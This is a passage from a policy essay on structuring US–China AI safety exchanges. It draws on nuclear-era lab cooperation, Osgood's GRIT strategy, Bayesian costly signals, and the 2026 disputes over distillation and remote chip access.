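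AI scientists could attempt something similar without asking a laboratory for access. American and Chinese researchers could each run the same test for self-copying on two open-weight models, one from each country, and publish the results together. This would show whether two rival teams can agree on what counts as an escape, though it would reveal nothing about the unpublished models that worry governments most.

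### Russian laboratories after 1992

After the Soviet Union broke up, American officials feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills, or the plutonium in their storerooms. In December 1991 Energy Secretary James Watkins asked the directors of the American weapons laboratories what could be done, and Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos suggested asking the Russians. In February 1992 the directors of Russia's two main weapons laboratories visited the United States. Hecker and his counterpart at Livermore, John Nuckolls, then travelled to the closed cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk. Both governments approved the visits.

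The scientists began with physics they could publish, including joint experiments with extremely strong magnetic fields at Sarov in 1993. In 1994 the US Energy Department allowed its laboratories to work directly with Russian institutes on protecting nuclear material. They installed cameras, radiation detectors at the gates and computerised inventories, often using equipment the Russian institutes had designed or built. American spending on such work grew from a few million dollars in 1994 to more than $100 million a year by the end of the decade.

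Money was central to the arrangement. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the laboratory at Snezhinsk, shot himself after months of being unable to pay his staff. American contracts gave directors like him a way to keep their laboratories running, which helps explain why the Russians tolerated so much foreign interest in their storerooms.

The programme changed how dozens of Russian sites guarded and counted their material, though nobody can know how many thefts it prevented. It declined as Russia recovered, because Moscow needed the money less and Russian security services grew stricter about access. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Washington suspended much of the scientific contact. That December, Russia told the United States it would no longer accept help securing material at Russian sites.

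American and Chinese AI laboratories already have money and pride, so nobody can repeat this bargain with them. The order of the work is easier to copy. The two sides in the original bargain spent about two years on publishable science before turning to the buildings that held plutonium.

### The exchange with China's weapons laboratories

Early visits between American and Chinese nuclear scientists taught the Americans enough about China's test tunnels to improve their estimates of the yields of its weapons, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). These contacts ended in the late 1980s. In February 1994, six senior officials from the Chinese nuclear complex toured the American laboratories on a visit arranged through a back channel Los Alamos scientists had opened.

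This time the US government took charge early. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Energy Department to set up an exchange to support American arms control policy. The American laboratories' directors proposed it in January 1995 to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the academy accepted. Prindle, who managed the China programmes at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the exchange in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) as unofficial but closely overseen by both governments. The State Department chaired a group of agencies that decided which subjects were acceptable. On the Chinese side, a defence science commission supplied the money and gave final approval.

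Even at its peak, the programme paid for only the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories, and unlike the Russian programme it sent no money abroad. Its main product was a demonstration near Beijing in July 1998 of how to protect and track nuclear material in a vault. The Americans supplied sensors and software, and the Chinese supplied the building, the nuclear material and measuring equipment.

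A workshop in August 1997 covered how American weapons scientists help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. At the end, one of the academy's representatives said that his colleagues were the country's experts and "the government has to listen to us". China issued new export regulations that week, so the workshop could not have caused them, but it may have helped the people who would apply them. The American embassy valued the workshop as its only access to the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

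Goodwill did not always secure cooperation. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both sides analyse the seismic signals from mining blasts. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data would let outsiders work out the size of past explosions. A similar worry had led Soviet officers to seal the instruments in Kazakhstan. The Soviet scientists had found a way to take part without revealing their tests, but the Chinese institute did not offer one.

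The contacts ended because of events in Washington. A U.S. House committee under Christopher Cox was investigating satellite launches when it learned in October 1998 that China had obtained design information on the W-88, an advanced American warhead. In November and December it heard testimony on the losses, and it approved its report on 30 December. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* describes the committee's record on these losses as much thinner than its record on satellites.

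The Select Committee concluded that Chinese scientists had used meetings with American laboratories for "elicitation", in which a visitor shows that he already knows part of an answer so that his host will supply the rest. The committee said that American scientists had given away useful information in this way, but the examples remain classified. The best public case is Peter Lee, who admitted passing on secrets about submarine detection and miniature nuclear explosions during lectures in China. He gave one lecture in 1985, years before the exchange began. He gave the other in 1997, while working for an American defence contractor, at a Beijing institute that was also a partner in the exchange.

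Defenders of the exchange replied that it had strict controls. In a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), Marco Di Capua, the physicist responsible for Chinese affairs at Livermore, complains that the Cox committee applied the same label to the loose contacts of the 1980s and the supervised programme of the 1990s. In the later programme, Chinese visitors stayed out of classified areas, except for courtesy calls on a director. American delegations travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence officers briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards.

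Di Capua was defending his own field, and written rules do not show how people behaved. The committee reported that scientists from one American laboratory had met foreign counterparts in a Holiday Inn in Albuquerque to avoid its security procedures. Still, the dates of the W-88 theft suggest that the exchange of the 1990s was probably not the main source of leaks. A panel that reviewed the intelligence agencies' damage assessment gave the fairest verdict. It warned of the dangers of contact between weapons specialists, but added that the value of such contact "should not be lost in our concern about protecting secrets" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2000).

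That view did not prevail, and the exchange stopped after the committee's allegations. Fifteen years later, the physicist Hui Zhang was still urging the two countries to resume it with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). The suspicion has continued since the programme ended. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 another congressional committee claimed research involving an American professor had helped China's nuclear weapons programme, and that the Chinese embassy dismissed the committee's report as a smear.

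The exchange had far more official permission than Cochran's but much less protection at home. Its organisers had listed the risk that a mishap, "real or perceived", could end the programme, but most of their safeguards were against leaks rather than accusations. Prindle wrote in 1998 that the programme needed better ways to tell people in Washington what it had learned. The NRDC's project, by contrast, had reporters and congressmen at its stations. If an AI exchange keeps its work secret from legislators as well as rivals, there may be nobody important who knows its purpose when someone accuses its participants of treason.

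### Running the meeting

An invitation works best if the recipient can show it to a suspicious superior. It should name the subject, list what nobody will ask for, and propose the same thing for both countries. Cochran dropped his first idea of monitoring only Nevada because it would have seemed to favour the Soviet Union and nobody would have funded it. For a meeting about runaway agents, the organiser might invite the person who runs containment tests at each laboratory, an independent scientist who can judge their answers, and a former official who will brief the relevant agency.

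The organiser should find out what each guest can decide and tell the others. If a researcher from a Chinese developer agrees that models need a test for self-copying and his company then releases one without it, his American colleagues may conclude that he lied, when he may only have been overruled. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) recommends making such limits clear to preserve trust. It also notes that Chinese participants will on average be closer to their government than Americans are to theirs, as Soviet scientists were at the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists from both blocs together to discuss nuclear arms.

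People therefore often complain that such guests only deliver messages their state has approved, and some do. Those messages are still useful for learning what the state would accept, and Velikhov would have been much less useful to Cochran if he had spoken only for himself. But relying on approved messages is a serious problem when the purpose is to find out whether a model is dangerous. The remedy is to ask for reasoning and data, because it is hard to prepare an official line in advance on how a test failed.

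The host country matters for practical as well as symbolic reasons. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both Washington and Beijing. A third country also has less reason to use a visiting scientist's visa in a political dispute, as Reagan's officials did with the Soviet seismologists. The source of funding matters too. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism.

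The agenda should move quickly from principles to a specific case. At a series of unofficial talks on military AI, American participants found that their Chinese counterparts preferred broad principles, so the Americans brought scenarios. In one, an error in the algorithm of a "Green-Land" weapon causes it to kill a pilot from "Blue-Land". The participants soon saw that nobody would believe Green-Land's apology unless it could show how it had tested the weapon. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* quotes a former senior American official who calls this a big eye-opener for the Chinese side.

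Discussing specific questions also reveals disagreements that general principles hide. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 per cent, then asked whether the result would be "one dead American". He may have been joking. The exchange was unpleasant, but the Americans learned more from it than they would have from another statement about responsible use.

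Most dialogues follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not say who said it. Guest and colleagues think it can also help to keep some names from the public, but that hiding them from governments is neither possible nor desirable. How much to publish depends on the aim. Participants testing a new position need privacy, since press coverage could make it impossible for their governments to adopt it. A demonstration, however, needs publicity, and Cochran's group went straight from the Bolshoi to the *New York Times* bureau on the night they signed.

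Organisers should brief their own government before and after a meeting. The American team that met in Thailand in May 2024 saw Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to report back on its return. Former officials often pass on the result in informal conversation with old colleagues. A written page is better because those colleagues can forward it. It should separate what the participants agreed on from what only one side said, and name a decision that an official could make.

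Some critics object that the other side will use these meetings to collect intelligence. The former official in Thailand assumed that somebody did so at every meeting. He accepted this because he wanted his arguments to reach the Chinese government, and an intelligence report might get them there faster. That answer works when the participants know no secrets, but the history of elicitation suggests that it fails for an engineer who works on an unreleased model.

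The follow-up should have a date and a specific purpose. Velikhov told the Americans to be back within about a month, and the NRDC raised roughly $1 million in three weeks to make that possible. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the project faced strong opposition in the Politburo, but by July the seismologists were already at work. If the group had waited for its next annual meeting, the opponents might have won by then.

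### The AI dialogues

The longest-running dialogue series with a public record is between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It began around 2019, and two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded it. By February 2024, the participants, who are experts on technology and national security, had met nine times in neutral countries. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that they reached a shared understanding that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

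Biden and Xi affirmed something very similar in Lima that November. The dialogue may have helped to make the idea familiar in Beijing, but the American government had already adopted the principle for its own weapons in 2022, and AI Safety in China credits the Lima statement to the official Geneva talks. The closest thing to direct testimony comes from a participant in the Thailand talks, who told DefenseScoop that without unofficial dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when the presidents met near San Francisco in 2023. He said officials had to become comfortable with the subject before they would recommend it to their leaders. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but his explanation is plausible.

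The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have also been compiling a glossary. For each of the first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", they set the two governments' published definitions side by side instead of inventing a compromise. This is useful if it shows where the governments disagree. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in the Thailand series, recalls that the two sides talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until they put their definitions on paper.

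The International Dialogues on AI Safety have different members and concentrate on loss of control. Leading computer scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua started them at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval or help build weapons of mass destruction, among other red lines. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, who led research at ByteDance, signed the proposal. Further meetings followed in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025.

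Zhipu's signature is a useful test of what such statements achieve. The company joined the Seoul commitments two months after the Beijing meeting, and the dialogue may have made that easier. But the British and Korean governments had organised the pledge, and Zhipu had still not fulfilled it by mid-2025. There is no public evidence that any developer has delayed a model or added a test because of the red lines. The Venice statement urged governments to prepare for AI emergencies, and China's 2025 national emergency plan covers AI incidents, but nobody has shown that the statement influenced the plan.

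American and Chinese commercial developers have rarely met in person. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice the previous year. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. In April 2025, Singapore hosted the AI safety research conference that produced the first *Singapore Consensus*. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI attended, while the best-known Chinese participants were academics. American developers have thus heard much less from the engineers who build Chinese models than from Chinese professors, who can explain Beijing's thinking but cannot change what DeepSeek tests.

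Third countries have helped with the substance of talks as well as hosting them. Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, over the objections of some British politicians, and the United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which recognised the risk of catastrophic harm. Singapore has contributed a list of research problems, which is easier for a state-backed scientist to sign because it commits nobody to a policy. But Chinese officials have good reason to doubt the neutrality of Britain, a close American ally, and Singapore has no frontier developer whose conduct it can offer as an example.

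Unofficial channels have continued to inform the official one in 2026. In Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who founded the Tsinghua centre, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, her colleague Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She proposed narrower work, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models, exercises based on AI accidents and a way to communicate about incidents. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September resembles the last of these proposals. The resemblance only suggests influence, because American experts had independently been making similar proposals and AI Safety in China cautions that essays like Xiao's do not state official policy. In the same month, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept being "folded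 passively" into reviews and rules that the United States had defined alone.

### When to change a dialogue or stop it

A dialogue can go on for years because its participants enjoy it, even if nobody uses its results. After the third meeting, organisers can ask each participant who in their government or company has read the result and what that person did next. If nobody can answer, the group should replace a few of its founders with people such as a laboratory's head of testing or a recently retired official. How many to replace is a matter of judgement. Guest and colleagues point out that newcomers create more relationships, while repeated meetings between the same people can create particularly strong ones, and they expect the right balance to vary by case.

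If the participants keep agreeing only on principles, the organiser can give both teams a specific case and ask each to write down separately what it would do in the first hour. If the answers are similar, they are worth sending to officials. If one team repeatedly refuses to answer, the subject is probably too sensitive for that team, and the organiser should try a narrower one. The mining-blast proposal of 1996 failed because its subject was too sensitive for one team, but other parts of the same programme went ahead.

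When the governments take up the subject themselves, the unofficial group should give its notes to the official delegations and move on to a subject they have not yet discussed. If it keeps negotiating the same text, either government can play the two channels against each other.

A meeting should stop at once if a participant faces arrest or dismissal for attending, or if the organiser learns that someone has disclosed a controlled secret. It should also stop if one side insists on seeing material that the agreed measure does not require. The question Cochran asked in Kazakhstan is a helpful test. When the Soviet side would not let the Americans record its weapons tests, he asked whether the project could still show what it had set out to show. He signed because it could. Otherwise, he should have refused, even though he had already brought 20 tons of equipment.

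## Ordering the first moves, concessions and pressure

Once rivals are talking, each would usually prefer the other to make the first concession. A government that goes first may get nothing back and will then look foolish at home. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way around this in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT, and took the idea from the arms race. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a student meeting that every military move in the Cold War provoked a matching one. He reasoned that rivals who respond so reliably to threats might also respond to restraint.

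### Osgood's steps

Suppose the American government wants Chinese developers to cut their AI agents off from the internet during tests. Under Osgood's method it would proceed like this:

1. It announces a small act in public and gives a date. For example, it will publish on 1 March the checklist its own testers use to isolate an agent.
2. It carries out the act on that date, even if relations have worsened in the meantime.
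3. It invites China to do something similar, without demanding it.
4. If China responds, it answers with a slightly larger act. If China does not, it tries another small one.
5. Throughout, it keeps its means of defence. Osgood, who was writing about nuclear powers, would have kept enough weapons to retaliate after any attack. In this example Washington would keep its cyber defences and its chip controls.

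The third step, inviting the rival to reciprocate without demanding it, is the least intuitive. The 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives* treats an initiative as genuine only if it comes without a demand for reciprocal action. A demand turns the initiative into an opening bid and lets opponents in the other capital call any reply a surrender. A rival that is only invited to respond can present its response as its own idea.

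Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes further rules from Osgood. The acts should come from different fields, such as science and trade as well as arms, and continue "over a considerable time period" whether or not the rival replies at once. The rival should also be unable to predict them. This last rule suits AI badly, because a Chinese official who first hears of an American initiative from a journalist will probably reject it to be safe. Giving Chinese officials a few days' private notice has little downside.

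Choosing the size of the first act is harder. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard expert on nuclear security, explains in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that the act must be small and reversible enough to preserve security, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. Many acts fail one condition or the other. Osgood himself seems to have grown more worried about being cheated. The arms control researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that the ten criteria he published in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

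She also cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival may behave well while the stakes are low but cheat when they rise, as they do with each round of GRIT. Osgood's method gives the initiator no way to tell when the rival is about to cheat.

### Costly signals

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd distinguishes a trustworthy rival, which would cooperate if it expected cooperation in return, from an untrustworthy one, which would exploit that cooperation. A conciliatory act helps a government tell which kind it faces if an untrustworthy rival would be less willing to perform it. Such an act is called a costly signal. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The withdrawal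 was a costly signal because a leader who planned to attack the West would have wanted to keep those tanks in place.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 0.4 chance that Beijing is trustworthy. It expects a trustworthy Beijing to send a certain signal 90 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one to send it 30 per cent of the time. Beijing then sends it. By Bayes' rule, Washington's new belief is

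(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67,

which is just above the 0.6 that made restraint rational in the earlier game.

This doesn't work if the signal is easy for both kinds of rival to send. Almost any government will say that it takes AI safety seriously. If both kinds would say so 95 per cent of the time, Washington's belief stays at 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.57) = 0.4, so it learns nothing from the statement, however warm the wording.

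The result depends heavily on how often an untrustworthy rival is assumed to send the signal. If it would do so 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, belief rises only to 0.5. To raise its belief from 0.4 to 0.6, Washington has to be confident that a hostile Beijing would send the signal no more than 40 per cent of the time, and an official who badly wants a deal can easily persuade himself of that.

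A missing signal also lowers belief that Beijing is trustworthy. The original 90 per cent figure assumes that a trustworthy Beijing can act when it wants to. On that assumption, belief falls to 0.04 / 0.46, or about 0.09, which looks like a good reason to give up. If Beijing's agencies are so divided that it would manage the signal only half the time, belief falls only to about 0.32. Osgood's advice to keep going after a silence makes much more sense in that case than when the rival could easily have replied.

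A second signal of the same kind adds less information than the first, because a hostile government that has decided to tolerate one inspection in the hope of a larger prize will probably tolerate the next. This is another form of Wheeler's objection, and a reason for later signals to require a greater sacrifice than earlier ones.

A gesture is good evidence of trustworthiness when an untrustworthy rival would give up much more by making it than a trustworthy one would. A grand reception for a visiting president is expensive but proves little, because a friendly government and a hostile one would spend about the same on it. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from its training data is more informative, because a government that planned to use the model for attacks would lose a capability it wanted. But a company might do this just to please its regulators, in which case it would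 reveal little about how Beijing would treat an agreement with Washington.

### Washington and Moscow in 1963

Three nuclear sequences show how much depends on which concessions come first and how easily each side can take them back.

| | 1963 test ban | North Korea, 1994–2002 | Iran, 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | Kennedy's public pledge to stop atmospheric tests | A North Korean freeze, in return for promised oil and reactors | A private American hint that Iran might keep some enrichment |
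| Easy to reverse | The pledge | The freeze and the oil deliveries | The lifting of American sanctions |
| Hard to reverse | Little | The reactors, once built | Iran's export of uranium and the disabling of a reactor core |
| Late delivery or departure | Momentum faded, but the treaty survived | The freeze collapsed within two months of the oil cut-off | Iran complied for a year, then broke the limits in stages |

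In *American University Commencement*, delivered on 10 June, Kennedy (1963) announced new test ban talks in Moscow. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere so long as other states did not, and would "not be the first to resume". The United States gave up little by promising this, since it had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could still test underground. The promise was also easy to withdraw, and any Soviet atmospheric test would have been detectable from far away.

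Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Kennedy's "Strategy of Peace" speech was the greatest by an American president since Roosevelt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers JFK's Strategy of Peace Speech*. Within five days of the speech, he ordered a halt to strategic bomber production, according to Clinton St. Quarterly. On 2 July he accepted a nuclear test ban that excluded underground tests, which ended the long quarrel over inspectors. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the text on 25 July and signed it on 5 August, according to the Council's *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

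People who favour GRIT often cite this as its great success. It resembles GRIT, but the case that Kennedy was following Osgood is weak. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew the book. Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, in one instance as a gift from a man in Ann Arbor, but this doesn't show that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The speech also did not produce everything that followed. The two sides agreed on the Washington–Moscow hotline ten days afterwards, but the Soviet government had accepted the idea in April.

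The sociologist Amitai Etzioni attributed the slowing of the thaw that autumn to the Americans' inability to control its pace. Moscow had begun to offer initiatives of its own, and Washington had to answer them or spoil the mood, while West Germany was objecting and an election year was coming. Bunn thinks this account ends too early, because the two countries made further reciprocal cuts under President Johnson, including in the production of material for bombs. Either way, Kennedy had no second and third move ready when the first one worked, and any government that prepares only for refusal can end up in the same position.

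### North Korea

The Agreed Framework, which American and North Korean negotiators signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994, required concessions from both sides from the start but left each side's most valuable one until the end. North Korea would freeze its small reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon, and stop work on two bigger reactors, while international inspectors watched. The United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003. North Korea would account fully for its past plutonium production only when much of the first new reactor was complete.

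North Korea froze the plants within weeks, but the Americans were slower. Oil shipments repeatedly arrived late, partly because Congress disliked paying for them, and the builders didn't pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan in 1998 and secretly sought equipment to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. American officials confronted it about the enrichment in October 2002, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil in November. By the end of December North Korea had restarted work at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors, and the following month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006.

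Defenders of the framework point out that North Korea made no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. Critics reply that it was cheating for some of that time and that sending more oil would have rewarded the cheating. Both are right about the facts, but the defenders have the better argument about how to respond. The enrichment programme was a serious breach, but it was years from producing a bomb, while the roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods beside the frozen plant already held enough plutonium for about half a dozen. Cutting off the oil put the plutonium freeze at risk while it was still working. Washington could have suspended work on the promised reactors, which North Korea valued more than the oil and which were still years away, and kept sending oil for as long as the inspectors stayed. Nobody can know whether Pyongyang would have accepted that.

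War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* later recommended using GRIT with North Korea, choosing initiatives that are easy to verify and persisting through many setbacks. The history of the framework strongly supports the first recommendation. Persistence is harder to judge, since the eight years of patience led to a real freeze but also allowed time for a hidden programme.

### Iran

American officials first met Iranians secretly in Oman in July 2012, and a more senior team under William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, returned in March 2013. Burns indicated that the United States might accept a small Iranian enrichment programme under strict limits, though it had insisted for years on none. Osgood would have wanted a public announcement, but that would probably have caused an uproar in Congress and in Israel before Iran had offered anything. Because the hint was private, Washington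 could deny or withdraw it. The secret talks were already under way when Bunn urged President Obama in June 2013 to attempt a bold public initiative.

Talks moved quickly after Hassan Rouhani became president of Iran in August 2013, and an interim agreement that November set out small exchanges over six months. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent and diluted or converted its stock of it. In return it received $4.2 billion of its own frozen money in eight instalments, some of which depended on progress with the dilution. If either side had stopped, the other would have lost one instalment's worth. Under the final agreement of July 2015, by contrast, Iran had to ship out most of its enriched uranium, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and fill the core of a reactor with concrete before the main sanctions ended in January 2016.

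On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Leaving missiles out had made the agreement possible, but it also gave opponents an easy objection. Trump could restore the sanctions with a signature, while Iran could not quickly get its uranium back. Iran stayed within the limits for a year, hoping Europe would make up its losses. It then exceeded them one at a time, about every two months, and said it would reverse each step if it got economic relief. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

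An agreement is safer when both sides can reverse their concessions at similar speed. In the Iran deal, the country that could leave with little harm to itself did so, and the other had no quick way to penalise it. For AI, this matters mainly for disclosures. A government can resume a suspended test or lift a delay on a product, but it can't take back a testing method once the rival has read it. Disclosures should therefore come in small instalments, as the Iranian money did.

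### Accusations and chips in 2026

Washington has put pressure on Chinese AI developers in 2026 over copying and computing power. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that in February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model and training their own systems on the answers, a practice known as distillation. By September the company alleged further attempts by seven laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, the three American security agencies made their own accusation and called distillation the "critical core" of how the Chinese companies develop models.

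Chinese firms probably have distilled American models, but the claim that this explains their success is much weaker. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* cites Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, among those who think distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent progress. His doubt is more persuasive because OpenAI is one of the alleged victims. American courts also haven't decided whether distillation violates trade secret law, according to The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?*

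The accusers have commercial interests too. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited the copying when it asked for tighter export controls. Such controls would hold back its competitors, although the company may also sincerely believe that they make the world safer. Beijing took the less charitable view and promised "countermeasures" if America used the allegations to contain Chinese developers, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

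The accusations are hard to use as pressure because Washington would struggle to tell whether a company had stopped distilling. Bessent has threatened sanctions against companies that distil covertly on an industrial scale, which at least identifies the conduct he wants to end, but the companies allegedly work through middlemen who resell access. A company that expects to be punished even if it stops has less reason to stop.

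The Commerce Department announced the chip rule next, on 16 November. It restricts renting advanced computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in other countries, a route around the controls on shipping chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold for data centres as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's power. One Nvidia H100 chip has roughly 15,800 units, so the limit for a Chinese company is about 760 of them, while developers train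 frontier models on tens of thousands.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Six days earlier, Bessent, who runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI dialogue, had told an audience that the two countries should exchange testing methods and set up an alert channel, The Straits Times reported. The rule and the proposals were both American policy, though a Chinese official could fairly wonder whether only one of them was.

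China's Commerce Ministry replied on 17 November that the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion. Xi was milder, saying in Shenzhen that the two sides should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* suggests that this is because officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions within the American administration and want to protect Xi's relationship with the president.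 China also has its own deadlines to use. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States was due to lapse in late November, and the trade truce ends on 10 January.

Kydd's reasoning suggests that Beijing should learn little about American intentions from the rule. The United States would probably have issued it whether it only feared dangerous models in hostile hands or wanted permanent dominance. If the chance of issuing it was 80 per cent under the first motive and 90 per cent under the second, a Chinese analyst who had thought the first motive 40 per cent likely should lower that only to about 37 per cent. The analyst may have learned more from the timing, because a government anxious to protect the new dialogue could have waited a week.

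The rule does not directly help safety cooperation. It lists no safety practice that would earn a Chinese company a licence, so it gives developers no reason to adopt one. It may still achieve its purpose of slowing them down.

### Should safety depend on chips?

Sheehan firmly rejects offering China looser chip controls in exchange for safer laboratories. Making AI safe, he argues, takes sustained effort on a problem that keeps changing, and a "half-hearted concession made to another country simply won't work". If Chinese officials want only a bargain over chips, he would have the Americans walk away. He does not discuss a further danger, which is that a government rewarded for each safety measure has a reason to withhold the next one until it is offered something in return.

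His argument is strongest where effort is hard to see. If a laboratory agreed to run a safety test in exchange for concessions, it could run the test carelessly and report that the model passed, and nobody abroad would know. The argument is weaker for acts that outsiders can observe, such as withholding a model's weights. North Korea had no interest in safety, but it kept Yongbyon shut for eight years in return for oil, while inspectors watched. Linkage can secure simple, visible acts, but most of what matters in AI safety is hard to specify and hard to observe.

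Bessent claims instead that China is willing to negotiate because the United States is ahead. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *US can hold AI talks with China* that he told CNBC in May he doubted such talks would be taking place if China held a comparable lead. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* adds that he expected to put American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". On this view, the chip controls help safety indirectly by preserving the American lead.

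Bessent may be partly right. China's interest did grow after Mythos, and a country that is behind can learn a lot from an exchange. But the United States was also ahead in Geneva in 2024, and those talks produced nothing. Kimmel draws the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity because it does not want to negotiate limits while it is behind. The two views are compatible because a trailing country will discuss how to test models but refuse to discuss slowing down. Bessent's theory therefore supports using talks now to settle modest matters, in case the American lead shrinks, but it gives little hope of a deal on the pace of development.

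Beijing argues that restrictions destroy the conditions for cooperation. When the agencies published their accusation in September, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning answered that two major AI powers "should strengthen cooperation". Chinese officials see a government that asks for help with AI risks while trying to cripple Chinese AI, and they suspect that the safety requests serve the same end. That suspicion is reasonable, and it will affect who in Beijing dares to support an exchange, but it is a poor reason to delay safety work. An escaped Chinese agent could shut down a Chinese hospital whether or not Tencent can rent chips in Malaysia. The new rule also does not prevent small-scale safety work, because renting the equivalent of several hundred H100s falls below its threshold and is enough to run many tests on a published model.

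China has itself used linkage. Kimmel recalls that it suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. He would keep export controls in the economic channels where the two governments already argue about them. This is good advice, but it has become hard to follow because the officials responsible for trade on both sides now handle AI as well. The two governments could at least give the safety work to a group of specialists with its own calendar, and agree not to cancel meetings over new restrictions. Washington could also avoid publishing restrictions in the week of a meeting.

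Exchanging safety measures for other safety measures avoids tying them to trade. If each country tests its AI agents for escape on condition that the other does too, both get something they want, and neither has a reason to stop if trade talks fail.

### A first year

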